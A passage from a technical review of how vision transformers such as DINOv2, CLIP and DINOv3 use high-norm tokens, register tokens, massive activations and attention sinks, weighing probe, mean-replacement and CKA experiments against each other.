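| four register tokens | 70.0 | 44.3 | 19.5 | 36.0 |
| separate weights | 70.0 | 46.2 | 20.5 | 36.5 |
| entmax-1.5 | 70.1 | 48.8 | 22.0 | 37.9 |

Separate weights improve VOC segmentation by 3.4 points in a model family without high-norm tokens, so their benefit can't come only from preventing high norms. They help less on ADE20K and not at all on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Entmax-1.5 does best on all three datasets, which suggests that both the exchange between patches and the readout matter. Su didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

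Su also found that adding the [CLS] vector to each patch's features improves segmentation. Patch features from early layers are more local, judging by which patches resemble [CLS], but they produce much worse segmentations than features from later layers. Global information therefore isn't harmful in itself. A patch of gray fur is easier to label correctly if its token also encodes that the image shows a cat, as long as the token still encodes the fur.

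## Stored image content or a constant bias

A probe can identify an aircraft from a high-norm token on a patch of empty sky, but this doesn't show that the rest of the network uses that token to get information about the aircraft. Another explanation is that the network needs such a token in every image but uses it only as a constant. Both explanations could account for why high-norm tokens appear on plain background and lose local information, since overwriting a redundant patch loses the least information, whether the token stores a summary of the image or a constant.

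### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few coordinates of a hidden state can be far larger than the rest. They call a coordinate a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. These values vary little across inputs. In the language model LLaMA2-13B, the largest one averages −1,277.5 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 14.6.

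CLIP and DINOv2 at size L also have massive activations, fewer than four per image. They always appear in the same coordinates but on patches that differ between images, and their values vary little across 1,000 images. A vector is at least as long as its largest coordinate, so the patch tokens that contain massive activations have high norms. MAE at size L and DINOv2 at size S, which have no high-norm tokens, have no massive activations either.

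To test what these values do, Sun and colleagues changed the two largest ones at layer 13 of CLIP ViT-L, where they first appear. Setting them to zero considerably lowered accuracy on ImageNet, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference. In the same test on the language model LLaMA2-7B, zeros lowered accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while averages left it at 68.94%.

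The network therefore depends on these coordinates, but not on their small variations between inputs. But the CLIP test provides little evidence about stored image content, because it left the other 1,022 coordinates of each token unchanged. Those coordinates could still encode the aircraft, and later layers could use that information.

### How a constant token acts on attention

Suppose that one token has the same key k′ and value v′ for every image. When token i attends to all tokens, the constant token gets the weight

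$$\beta_i = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d}}{e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d} + \sum_j e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}$$

where j runs over the other tokens. The output of the attention head for token i is then

$$o_i = (1-\beta_i)\,\tilde o_i + \beta_i v'$$

where õᵢ is the output that token i would get if the constant token weren't there. The constant token adds a multiple of a fixed vector and scales down everything else. With β = 0.9, for example, only a tenth of the usual output remains.

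k′ and v′ are constant, but β depends on the query. The effect can therefore vary between tokens and between images, unlike an ordinary bias, which always adds the same amount.

The attention bias in the models of Marouani and colleagues provides a constant key and value without needing a token to hold them. Sun and colleagues proposed this design and tried it on GPT-2, a small language model. With it, GPT-2 performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. Simpler versions, such as fixing the extra key and value at zero, didn't prevent them. These results suggest that GPT-2 develops massive activations because it needs an adjustable constant in attention.

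### Replacing register tokens with their averages

Register tokens take over the role of high-norm tokens and are easier to manipulate because their positions in the sequence are fixed. In DINOv2 ViT-g with registers, massive activations occur in only one of the four register tokens, and that token also receives most of the attention from [CLS] in the last layer.

Sun and colleagues applied mean replacement to all four register tokens after every layer, using averages over 10,000 ImageNet training images.

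| DINOv2 with four registers | ImageNet, original (%) | ImageNet, registers replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| S | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| B | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| L | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| g | 87.0 | 87.0 |

They also tested masked autoencoders fine-tuned to classify from the average of their patch tokens. In these models the [CLS] token has no role in the output, so it is effectively a register. Mean replacement left accuracy exactly the same at sizes B, L and H.

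After the replacement, image information can reach the output only through the other tokens, which are evidently enough for ImageNet. In the normal model, the registers could still contain useful information, as long as other tokens contain it too.

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, tried more replacements and more tasks. In DINOv3 and the version of DINOv2 that has registers, they replaced the registers after every layer with averages, random noise that matched the registers' mean and variance, or registers from other images. The table gives their results at size S, in percent.

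| Registers | ImageNet, DINOv2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | VOC segmentation, DINOv2 | VOC segmentation, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 67.3 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| zero | 48.4 | 25.4 | 61.7 | 47.6 |
| average | 67.0 | 62.1 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| noise | 67.0 | 62.0 | 71.5 | 78.6 |
| from other images | 67.8 | 62.0 | 71.2 | 78.6 |

Only zeroing does any damage, so testing it alone would make the registers seem to store something vital about the image. The results are similar at size B and for matching corresponding patches between two images.

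Registers from other images provide the most demanding test because they contain wrong information, whereas an average only lacks information about the particular image. If the model relied on registers to recognize a dog, registers from a picture of a truck should mislead it, but accuracy didn't fall. However, Parodi and colleagues shuffled the registers separately at each layer, so the wrong information came from many images and may have been less misleading than a consistent set from one image.

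When average registers replaced the image-specific ones, the final patch tokens had a cosine similarity to their normal values of 0.959 in DINOv2 and 0.999 in DINOv3. DINOv2's patch tokens therefore depend at least slightly on the registers' image-specific content, but the change is too small or too irrelevant to affect task performance.

As a comparison, Parodi and colleagues replaced [CLS] with its average and got 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet, which is chance level. They conclude that only registers can be replaced this way with little harm. But they also replaced [CLS] after the last layer, where it is the input to their classifier. The classifier therefore received the same vector for every image and couldn't have done better than chance. Replacing [CLS] only in earlier layers would be a fairer comparison. Ghiasi and colleagues did something close to this in a supervised ViT when they inserted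 a constant [CLS] just before the last layer, and the model kept most of its accuracy.

These results are weaker evidence about high-norm tokens than about registers. DINOv2 has no high-norm tokens at sizes S and B, so those models may have less need to store global information in registers. Sun and colleagues also tested sizes L and g, but only on ImageNet classification, where probes on ordinary tokens of DINOv2 ViT-g are almost as accurate as probes on high-norm ones. On Aircraft, the gap was 62 points. If any task needs the content of high-norm tokens, it is more likely to be a fine-grained one like Aircraft.

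### Replacing high-norm tokens with a constant

*Vision Transformers Don’t Need Trained Registers* includes a more direct test on an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 trained without registers. The researchers first moved the high-norm activity into a test-time register and averaged the register's key and value in each attention head over 1,000 images. They then removed the register, zeroed the register neurons, and gave each head its average key and value as an attention bias.

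| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| original | 71.3 |
| register neurons set to zero | 55.6 |
| register neurons set to zero, constant attention bias added | 71.3 |

The constant restores all the lost accuracy, even though no high-norm tokens remain in any layer. The model classifies by comparing its image vector with text vectors for the class names, so no newly trained classifier could have compensated for a change in the image vector. The 15.7-point loss must therefore have come from the missing constant, not from missing information about the image.

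This is the best evidence for the constant account in a model without registers. But the patches that would have had high norms are still in the sequence, and they can gather and pass on global information as ordinary tokens. The experiment shows that OpenCLIP doesn't need high-norm tokens if it gets a constant instead, at least for ImageNet, but not that the information in those tokens was useless to the original model.

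Trained registers may also do more than supply one constant. The researchers merged the four registers of DINOv2 ViT-L into one by keeping the largest-magnitude value in each coordinate. What other tokens received from the merged register had a cosine similarity of 0.834 to what they had received from the original four, so the largest activations account for much of the registers' contribution but not all.

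### Do high-norm tokens differ between images?

In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) argued that high-norm tokens contain almost no information about the image, whether global or local. They collected the final patch tokens of DINOv2 ViT-g for 500 ImageNet images. The high-norm tokens had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for the others, and nearly all pointed the same way. The angle between two of them averaged 3.1 degrees within an image, and the angle between the mean high-norm tokens of two different images averaged 5.5 degrees. Two patch tokens picked from the same image differ by 72.8 degrees on average.

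#### Predicting the direction from the weights

Wang and colleagues could even predict this direction without using any images. They approximated each layer by a linear map, written as a matrix E, and multiplied the matrices of successive layers:

$$G_\ell = E_\ell E_{\ell-1}\cdots E_0$$

They then calculated the direction of G_ℓ's longest outputs, called its leading left singular vector. From about layer 20 of 40 onward, this direction was very close to that of the real high-norm tokens.

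The idea comes from the power method, a standard way to find the dominant direction of a matrix. If a matrix multiplies one component of a vector by 1.5 and leaves another unchanged, ten multiplications make the first component 58 times as large. If the two components started out equal, the resulting vector is only 1 degree from the dominant direction, whatever the original vector encoded.

The calculation explains the shared direction well, but it can't show that the tokens contain no image information. In the example, the second component still has its original length and has only become small relative to the first. The linear maps also rely on the assumption that the input is a single token, which has no other tokens to attend to. Global information can't enter a patch under that assumption, so the calculation can't show whether it does in the real model.

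The reported angles also leave considerable room for image information. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector of length

$$2 \times 434 \times \sin(2.75^\circ) \approx 42$$

This is small compared with 434, but it is nearly three quarters of the entire length of an ordinary token.

#### Why cosine similarity hides the difference

Lappe and Giese made a similar objection using DINOv2 ViT-g with registers. They compared the highest-norm register token at the next-to-last layer between images and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the token is the same for every image, because a few huge coordinates in the vector dominate its cosine similarity.

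For example, take two vectors that both have a coordinate of 500, and let the rest of each vector have length 15. Suppose these remainders are perpendicular, so they have nothing in common. The cosine similarity is still

$$\frac{500^2}{500^2 + 15^2} = 0.999$$

A linear probe can give the large coordinate a weight of zero and classify the image from the other coordinates. This explains how Darcet and colleagues found so much global information in tokens that Wang and colleagues considered almost identical.

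The key and value maps are linear too, so attention can also discard the large coordinates. Lappe and Giese add that layer normalization shrinks these coordinates before attention, which makes the image-specific part more prominent.

#### What layer normalization leaves

Layer normalization has two steps, which have opposite effects here. Suppose the example vectors have 1,536 coordinates, as in ViT-g. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 12.8, reduces the large coordinate from 500 to 39 and the remainder from 15 to 1.2. All coordinates shrink by the same factor, so the cosine similarity stays at 0.999.

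Only the learned scales can change the balance between the large coordinate and the others. If the scale is 0.01 for the large coordinate and 1 for the others, the large coordinate falls to 0.39 while the remainder stays at 1.2. The cosine similarity between the two tokens then drops to 0.10.

However, the remainder is still about 33 times shorter than an ordinary token, which has a length of about 39 after the same division. Other tokens would therefore receive little of the high-norm token's image-specific part through attention unless the value map amplified it greatly.

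In language models, tokens with massive activations seem to act mainly as a near-constant bias. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that normalization turns these tokens into almost identical vectors with only a few coordinates far from zero. They argue that this erases most of what distinguishes these tokens from one another, and that the model uses the result as a fixed parameter.

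This may not carry over to ViTs. In these language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Massive activations appear most reliably on the first token, which therefore can't contain any information about the rest of the text. In a ViT, every patch can gather information from the whole image.

The same arithmetic may explain why zeroing a massive activation is so harmful. Without the coordinate of 500, layer normalization would increase the norm of the remaining coordinates from 15 to 39 instead of shrinking it to 1.2. The token would enter attention as a very different vector, with a different key and value.

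### What attention sinks do

High-norm tokens usually receive a lot of attention, which makes them attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of sinks in language and vision models and lists two closely related ideas among the main explanations. One is the implicit attention bias described above. The other is that a sink lets an attention head add almost nothing to a token when it has no useful information to add. Softmax makes the head's attention weights sum to one, so they can't all be zero, but the head's output is still close to zero if most of the weight goes to a token whose value vector is near zero.

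The survey defines a sink as a token that receives extreme attention despite containing little information, and counts background patches in ViTs as examples. This presupposes that those patches contain little information, which is in dispute because probes find plenty in them.

#### Switching a head off or broadcasting a vector

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish two functions that look the same in an attention map. A no-op sink has a value vector (v′ in the formula for oᵢ) near zero, so a head that attends to it contributes almost nothing. A broadcast sink has a value vector of normal length, so the head adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to it.

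They also show that a head can't easily switch itself off any other way once its attention is concentrated on one token. Suppose that each receiving token gives the sink s at least 1 − ε of its attention, that the head's output has length at most δ, and that no value vector is longer than V. Then

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The other tokens can contribute a vector of length at most εV, so they can cancel the sink's contribution only if it is no longer than that. If the sink gets 90% of the attention and the output is exactly zero, the sink's value vector can have length at most V/9.

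To check that transformers can learn both functions, Fesser and colleagues trained tiny models on artificial tasks. In one task, the attention head had to leave some tokens unchanged. After training, those tokens gave 99.3% of their attention to a sink whose value vector was about 1/125 as long as an ordinary one, while the other tokens gave it only 1.2%. In another task, a model had to copy content from one token to all the others, and it learned to use that token as a broadcast sink. Replacing the sink's value with one from a different example changed the output to reflect that example's content. A sink can therefore pass on specific content if the training task requires it.

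#### Swapping sinks in trained models

Both kinds of sink appear in DINOv2 ViT-g. No-op sinks are mostly in the early and middle layers, and their value vectors are less than a fifth of the usual length. Broadcast sinks are mostly in the deeper layers, where high-norm tokens also occur. Adding registers moves most of the sinks into the registers, but both kinds remain, and most are no-op sinks.

Fesser and colleagues then changed the value vectors of sinks in trained ViTs and measured how much the final patch tokens changed.

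| Change to the sink's value | No-op sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| set to zero | little effect | large effect |
| use the head's average sink value | little effect | much smaller effect |
| use a sink value from another image | little effect | much smaller effect |
| use the value of an ordinary token | large effect | large effect |

Broadcast sinks are the only sinks that could pass much image content to other tokens. The patches depend on the vector these sinks send, but a vector from a different image works nearly as well. In the heads tested, broadcast sinks therefore seem to send mostly a constant.

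Swapping has a smaller effect than zeroing, but Fesser and colleagues don't claim it has none, so some image content may get through. They also measured only the final patch tokens, so the test could miss content that a sink passes only to [CLS], where a summary of the image would matter most.

Another experiment supports the idea that heads use sinks to switch themselves off. Fesser and colleagues trained a ViT-L with gates that let each head scale down its own output. No-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, as expected if the gates do the same job as those sinks. Broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. They trained only one model of each kind, and under a stricter definition the standard model had almost no no-op sinks to begin with, so the drop in no-op sinks is a fragile result.

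#### Sinks without massive activations

An attention sink doesn't need a massive activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained language models with 7 billion parameters and changed one part of the design at a time. Adding a second normalization step at the output of each attention and MLP block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of attention sinks only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%. The model also predicted text slightly better. With another kind of normalization, the largest activation fell to 153 and sinks became more common.

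High norms may therefore be just one way to produce a stable key and value. This fits with DINO having background patches that resemble [CLS] but no high-norm tokens, although none of these studies tested whether DINO's patches act as sinks of either kind.

### Decodable, used or indispensable

The probes and the replacement experiments seem to contradict each other partly because they test different claims about the information in a token.

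| Experiment | Claim it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| linear probe on a high-norm token | decodable | strongly supported |
| similarity of high-norm tokens between images | none of the three directly | the large shared part is nearly constant |
| average values for massive activations | indispensable, but only for those coordinates | not supported |
| average registers, or registers from other images | indispensable | not supported for the tasks tested |
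| constant attention bias instead of high-norm tokens | indispensable | not supported for ImageNet |
| sink values from other images | used | weak effect on the patches |

Image information can be decodable from a token without the network using it. A high-norm token still attends to other tokens in every layer and adds what it receives to its hidden state, so it can accumulate a summary of the image even if the rest of the network uses it only as a constant bias.

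Such content can still be useful to a different system. For example, *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) proposes using test-time registers as a source of global information for generating images.

The replacement experiments are strong evidence that ImageNet classification does not require the stored content, but weaker evidence about whether the model normally uses it. Accuracy would also stay unchanged if the model used class information from both registers and patches but could classify with either alone. Researchers could test for use by giving the registers consistent content from one other image in all layers and checking whether the [CLS] output moves toward that image. Fesser and colleagues did this kind of test in their artificial copying task, where the output followed the inserted content, but none of these studies reports such a test for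 class information in a trained ViT.

None of them replaced the complete high-norm patch tokens of DINOv2 ViT-g with averages and then tested the model on Aircraft or Cars, either. The probe results support stored image content most strongly for this model and this kind of task. If accuracy fell sharply after the replacement, the constant-bias explanation would be incomplete. If it didn't, the model would have to get the aircraft type from [CLS] or the ordinary patches, even though a probe can hardly find it in any single ordinary patch.

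## What changes when register tokens are added

Training a model with register tokens is another way to find out what high-norm tokens do. Registers don't correspond to image patches, so if a model needs a few tokens to store global information or supply a constant, it can use registers without losing information about any patch. Comparing models with and without registers shows which information leaves the patch tokens and which stays.

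### How trained registers work

Darcet and colleagues insert the registers right after the patch embedding, so they pass through every layer together with [CLS] and the patch tokens. Like [CLS], each register starts from a learned vector that is the same for every image. Four registers lengthen the sequence for a 224-pixel image from 257 to 261 tokens and increase computation by less than 2%. The Memory Transformer, an earlier design for translating text, used extra tokens in the same way.

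The model discards the registers after the last layer, during both training and inference. No loss applies to their output, so training does not directly specify what they store. They can affect the result only when other tokens attend to them.

Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 ViT-L/14 with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers to find out how many a model needs. One register removed the visible spots from the attention maps and brought most of the improvement in segmentation and depth estimation. ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more registers, and they chose four. An image can contain several high-norm patches, so if one register can replace them all, those patches probably served much the same function.

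### What moves and what stays

In models trained with registers, unusually high norms appear only in the registers and no longer in the patch tokens. Darcet and colleagues tested whether the global information had moved too by training linear probes on single tokens from a model without registers and a model with one register. They used Aircraft, a dataset of aircraft types.

| Token | Accuracy without registers (%) | Accuracy with one register (%) |
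|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 84.6 | 85.2 |
| high-norm patch | 73.3 | none left |
| register | none | 71.1 |
| ordinary patch | 15.5 | 14.5 |

The register scores almost as high as the high-norm patches did, and the ordinary patches score about the same as before. So the global information that was concentrated in the high-norm patches moves into the register, while the ordinary patches keep the same small amount they had.

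Aircraft is a weak test of that last point because the probe's accuracy on ordinary patches was already so low. ImageNet would be a better test, since ordinary tokens of DINOv2 ViT-g reach 65.8% there, which leaves much more room for a drop. The Point-in-Box results suggest that accuracy might not drop, because background patches in models with registers resemble [CLS] as often as before.

Local information in ordinary patches hardly changes either. A probe correctly identifies an ordinary patch's grid cell 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with four registers. Pixel reconstruction error is 15.9 without registers and 16.0 with them. Registers therefore seem to preserve local information in the few patches that would have become high-norm tokens, while leaving the other patches largely unchanged.

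#### Patches and [CLS]

A result from Parodi and colleagues suggests a wider change. They set the [CLS] token to zero after every layer and measured how well a linear probe could segment VOC images from the patch tokens. The table gives their results at size S, in percent.

| Model | Normal | [CLS] set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 without registers | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 71.3 | 70.7 |
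| DINOv3 (has registers) | 78.5 | 78.5 |

Losing [CLS] ruins the patch tokens in models without registers but makes almost no difference in models with them. The same contrast appears at size B and when the task is matching parts of objects between two photographs. Parodi and colleagues conclude that registers take over the global computation, which makes the patches less dependent on [CLS].

However, this experiment relies on zeroing, which the same study found to be misleading for registers. In a small model without registers or high-norm tokens, [CLS] may supply the constant for attention. Setting it to zero would then remove the constant, while a model with registers would still get one from them. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring segmentation again with [CLS] replaced by its average. Parodi and colleagues made this replacement but report only its effect on classification.

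They also measured the effective rank of the patch tokens, which is roughly the number of independent directions that the patches of one image occupy. In the last layer, the median is 13.5 in DINOv2, 8.7 in DINOv2 with registers and 4.0 in DINOv3. They expected the rank to fall if registers took over global work from the patches. But it also falls if all patches share a large common component, which could well be global information. Halfway through the network, DINOv2 has a higher rank with registers than without them (41.7 against 32.3). The measure therefore can't show where the global information is.

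### Effects on other tasks

Darcet and colleagues trained DeiT-III and OpenCLIP at size B and DINOv2 at size L, each with and without registers. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the model without registers. The depth column gives the error in estimating distances in indoor scenes, so lower is better. The last column shows how often LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels, locates an object in VOC 2007.

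| Model | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K segmentation (%) | Depth error | LOST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Adding registers has little effect on classification and segmentation, but it has a large effect on LOST with two of the three models. Training can make a probe robust to a few unusual tokens, whereas LOST is untrained and uses the similarities between patches directly. It links every pair of patches with positive similarity and starts from the patch with the fewest links, because an object usually covers less of the image than the background does. A high-norm background token may also have few links, in which case LOST starts from the background instead of the object.

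OpenCLIP doesn't benefit from registers, and Darcet and colleagues have a good explanation. For this model they ran LOST on the value vectors, which show no spots even without registers, so registers had none to remove.

Adding registers closes about three quarters of the gap between DINOv2 and DINO, which reaches 61.9% with LOST. The remaining gap could come from global information in ordinary patches, although the two models differ in many other ways.

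### Registers added after training

A model trained with registers has different weights from one trained without them, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the registers with everything else that changed during training. Test-time registers avoid this problem because they are added to a finished model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* appends one extra token, set to zero, and moves the activity of the register neurons into it. The high norm then appears in the extra token instead of the patches. The starting value made little difference to a probe on the token's final value, which reached 84.5% to 84.6% ImageNet accuracy whether the token started as zeros, random numbers or the average patch.

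In DINOv2 ViT-L, a test-time register yields 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a high-norm patch in the unmodified model. A trained register yields 83.1%. The model with trained registers has four of them and might divide the information between them, so this small difference doesn't show that trained registers together hold less.

| DINOv2 ViT-L | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K segmentation (%) | Depth error | LOST (%) |
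|---|---|---|---|---|
| no registers | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2 |
| four trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2 |
| one test-time register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8 |

Outside ImageNet, the test-time register provides nearly all the benefits of trained registers without changing any weights. The original model's ordinary patches must therefore already have been good enough for these tasks. Retraining with registers doesn't seem to improve how the model handles those patches.

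LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a language model that answers questions about images using patch tokens from a CLIP encoder, kept its average score of 46.2 on eight benchmarks when it no longer received high-norm tokens. The researchers removed these tokens by giving the encoder a test-time register and not passing the register on to the language model. The model therefore either didn't need whatever global information it had been getting from them or could get it from the other tokens. The researchers didn't probe the patches that would otherwise have become high-norm tokens, so we don't know how much global information those patches still gather.

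#### Why one register is enough

The researchers split what each token receives through attention into a part from the registers R and a part from all other tokens:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in R} A_{ij}\, v_j + \sum_{j \notin R} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Spreading the register neurons in DINOv2 ViT-L over two to five test-time registers, instead of one, changed the register part in the last layer only slightly. Its cosine similarity to the one-register version was 0.998 with two registers and 0.985 with five.

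This fits the idea that registers supply a constant, since one token can do that as well as five. But if the register part is mostly constant, its cosine similarity will be high regardless of changes in the small part that depends on the image. The measurement therefore shows that one register is enough to supply the constant, but it is weaker evidence about the storage of image information.

The similarity of only 0.834 for the four merged registers indicates that trained registers are less interchangeable. Darcet and colleagues also found that different registers attend to different objects in some images, and that on average one of the four attends more to the image borders. All four attend to wide areas, like [CLS] and unlike a typical patch. Since a token collects information from wherever it attends, this wide attention is consistent with registers gathering global information, but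 it doesn't show that other tokens retrieve it.

### What the final [CLS] vector draws on

Lappe and Giese tested a common assumption about ViTs, which they call the patch integration assumption. It holds that the final [CLS] vector is essentially an average of patch features, weighted by attention. The assumption fails if [CLS] takes its information from registers instead, even if the attention map over the patches looks clean.

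One experiment compared the total attention from [CLS] to all registers with its total attention to all patches, in the last layer of the four released DINOv2 models with registers. The images were photographs of everyday scenes from COCO. Most of the attention goes to the patches in sizes S and B, but the registers get more in sizes L and g. The split in the giant model (g) varies a lot from image to image. For some pictures [CLS] attends mainly to patches, and for others almost none of the attention goes to them.

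Parodi and colleagues report that the registers in the two small models receive 17.9% (size S) and 25.6% (size B) of the last-layer attention from [CLS].

#### Cutting off one group

Attention weights alone don't show how much a token contributes, so Lappe and Giese set the last-layer attention from [CLS] to either the patches or the registers to zero and kept its attention to the other group. They compared the resulting register-based and patch-based outputs with the normal one. They left out the residual connection, which adds the previous [CLS] vector, to compare only what the last layer collects.

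To compare the outputs, they used linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of X be the normal output for one image and each row of Y the patch-based output for the same image, with the average over all images subtracted from both. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\;\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

The matrix XXᵀ contains the similarity between every pair of images in the normal output, and YYᵀ contains the same for the patch-based output. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two matrices. It is 1 if both outputs give the same pairwise similarities, even if their vectors point in different directions.

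A CKA below 1 doesn't mean that information is missing. Suppose there are four photographs: a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a car indoors and a car outdoors. One output is +1 for dogs and −1 for cars, and a second is +1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. The CKA between them is 0. A third output that contains both numbers has a CKA of 0.71 with the first, although it encodes dogs and cars just as well.

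On this measure, the patch-based output matches the normal output almost exactly in the S and B models, but in the giant model the register-based output is closer to the normal output than the patch-based one is. This holds for both COCO and ImageNet photographs.

At size B, a quarter of [CLS]'s attention goes to the registers, yet removing their contribution hardly affects the arrangement. The registers may contribute almost the same vector for every image, which would explain the result because CKA subtracts the average and so ignores any constant.

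#### A classifier trained on one image per class

A classifier trained on the normal output did poorly on the patch-based output at model sizes L and g, even though the right class only had to be among its top five answers. Lappe and Giese conclude that the last layer of these models doesn't take class information from the patches.

Unlike CKA, this test is affected by constant offsets. If the registers add a fixed vector to every normal output, removing them shifts all the test vectors away from those the classifier was trained on, and its accuracy may fall even though the patches supply all the class information. Subtracting each output's average before the test would fix this.

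The same caution applies to one photograph in the paper, for which the patch contribution in the giant model has a cosine similarity of −0.0092 to the total, so the two are nearly perpendicular. Lappe and Giese say that not every image gives such an extreme result. A long constant vector from the registers could also bring the similarity close to zero. If the register contribution is 20 times as long as the patch contribution and perpendicular to it, the patch contribution's similarity to the total is only 0.05, even if everything specific to the image comes from the patches.

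The CKA results are thus the strongest part of the evidence. A vector that is the same for every image can't explain them.

#### The skip connection

The giant model without registers also takes little from its patches in the last layer. Here the researchers looked at the residual connection, which they call the skip connection. With h for the hidden state that enters the layer and C for [CLS], the state after attention is

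$$h'_C = \underbrace{\sum_{i} A_{Ci}\, v_i}_{\text{patches}} + A_{CC}\, v_C + \underbrace{h_C}_{\text{skip}}$$

(The formula leaves out a learned map that the model also applies to the attention output.) The last term carries all the information already in [CLS]. It has no attention weight, so an attention map doesn't show it. Lappe and Giese compared the lengths of the patch and skip terms. Both terms matter in the three smaller models, but the skip term is much longer in the giant model.

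At sizes S, B and L, the [CLS] vector also changes abruptly in the last layer, so the patches have a strong influence there. In the giant model, the vector is nearly final before that layer. The CKA results are consistent with this, since in the larger models the patch term alone doesn't arrange the images as the full output does.

The length of the skip term is a rough measure, because a few large coordinates that are the same for every image could account for much of it. The CKA comparison doesn't have this weakness.

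In this model, the patch term includes the high-norm patches. If these patches store global information for the giant model, [CLS] must therefore have received most of the information it uses from them before the last layer. The same applies to ordinary patches. All of [CLS]'s information about the image had to come from patches at some point, but the last-layer tests don't show whether it relied on high-norm or ordinary patches in earlier layers.

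Lappe and Giese suspect that the largest models have more capacity than their training task requires, so they can summarize the image early and carry the summary to the output in a few tokens, whether these are high-norm patches, registers or [CLS] itself. They recommend building models without registers and without a [CLS] token in the hidden layers. CaiT comes close to this design because it adds [CLS] only for the last two layers. In experiments by Marouani and colleagues, it did slightly worse than a standard ViT on most tasks. Lappe and Giese note that nobody has compared models of matched complexity to see whether closer ties between [CLS] and patches reduce performance.

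### Why average registers work just as well

Mean replacement gives the model the same registers for every image. When Sun and colleagues did this after every layer of the giant model, its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0%. This seems to conflict with the findings above, since mean replacement should lower accuracy if the last layer relies on registers.

The studies conflict only on the large models. Parodi and colleagues tested sizes S and B, where they replaced the registers with averages, noise or registers from other images. Lappe and Giese also found that the last layer hardly depends on registers at those sizes. For L and g, each side has only one study, and several explanations could reconcile the two.

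The experiments remove different things. Cutting off the registers removes both their constant part and their image-specific part, while mean replacement keeps the constant part. CKA ignores a fixed vector, but a constant token can still affect [CLS] differently from image to image, because the softmax weight it receives depends on each image's [CLS] query.

This could explain even the most surprising result, the close match between the register-based output and the normal one in the giant model. Suppose each of the four registers is the same for every image. In each of the 24 heads, [CLS] still gives each register a weight that depends on the image. The register-based output can therefore vary with 96 weights, which reflect information [CLS] already held about the image. [CLS] would seem to be reading this information from the registers when only its attention to them varied. Lappe and Giese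 could test this by repeating their comparison with each register replaced by its average across images. If the register-based output still matched the normal one, the content of the registers wouldn't be the reason.

Another explanation is that the model compensates for the missing information. When the registers carry averages from the start, [CLS] and the patches can still exchange information in all 40 layers, so [CLS] may collect from the patches what it would otherwise have read from the registers. A change to the last layer comes too late for [CLS] to do this. If this explanation is right, the normal model does use image content from its registers but can manage without it.

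The residual connection may also matter. Lappe and Giese left it out when they compared registers and patches, but in the real model it carries the earlier [CLS] vector to the output. If that vector is nearly complete, as in the giant model without registers, whatever [CLS] receives in the last layer may change the output little.

Finally, the studies measured different things. CKA responds to any change in how a model arranges images, including changes unrelated to their class. A model with average registers might arrange images differently by lighting or style and still classify them equally well. Fel and colleagues, using a sparse autoencoder, report that DINOv2's registers encode lighting and style.

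None of these studies tests any of the four explanations. Parodi and colleagues say that replacing registers in a single layer, or only in late layers, might reveal a dependence that their method misses. The most useful experiment would replace the giant model's registers with averages in the last layer only and compute CKA with the normal output, including the residual connection. A high value would mean that the last layer needs registers but not their image content. Otherwise, the layer uses the content, and repeating the replacement in every layer would show whether earlier layers can compensate.

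### DINOv3 and the decline of patch features

DINOv3 shows that registers have limits. Siméoni and colleagues compared ways of preventing high norms in their 7-billion-parameter model after 150,000 training steps. One method, attention bias, uses a learned constant key and value. Value gating is simpler and adds a learned vector to the output of attention.

| Method | ADE20K segmentation (%) | ImageNet (%) |
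|---|---|---|
| none | 53.2 | 86.4 |
| value gating | 52.2 | 86.3 |
| attention bias | 52.7 | 86.5 |
| four registers | 53.0 | 86.6 |

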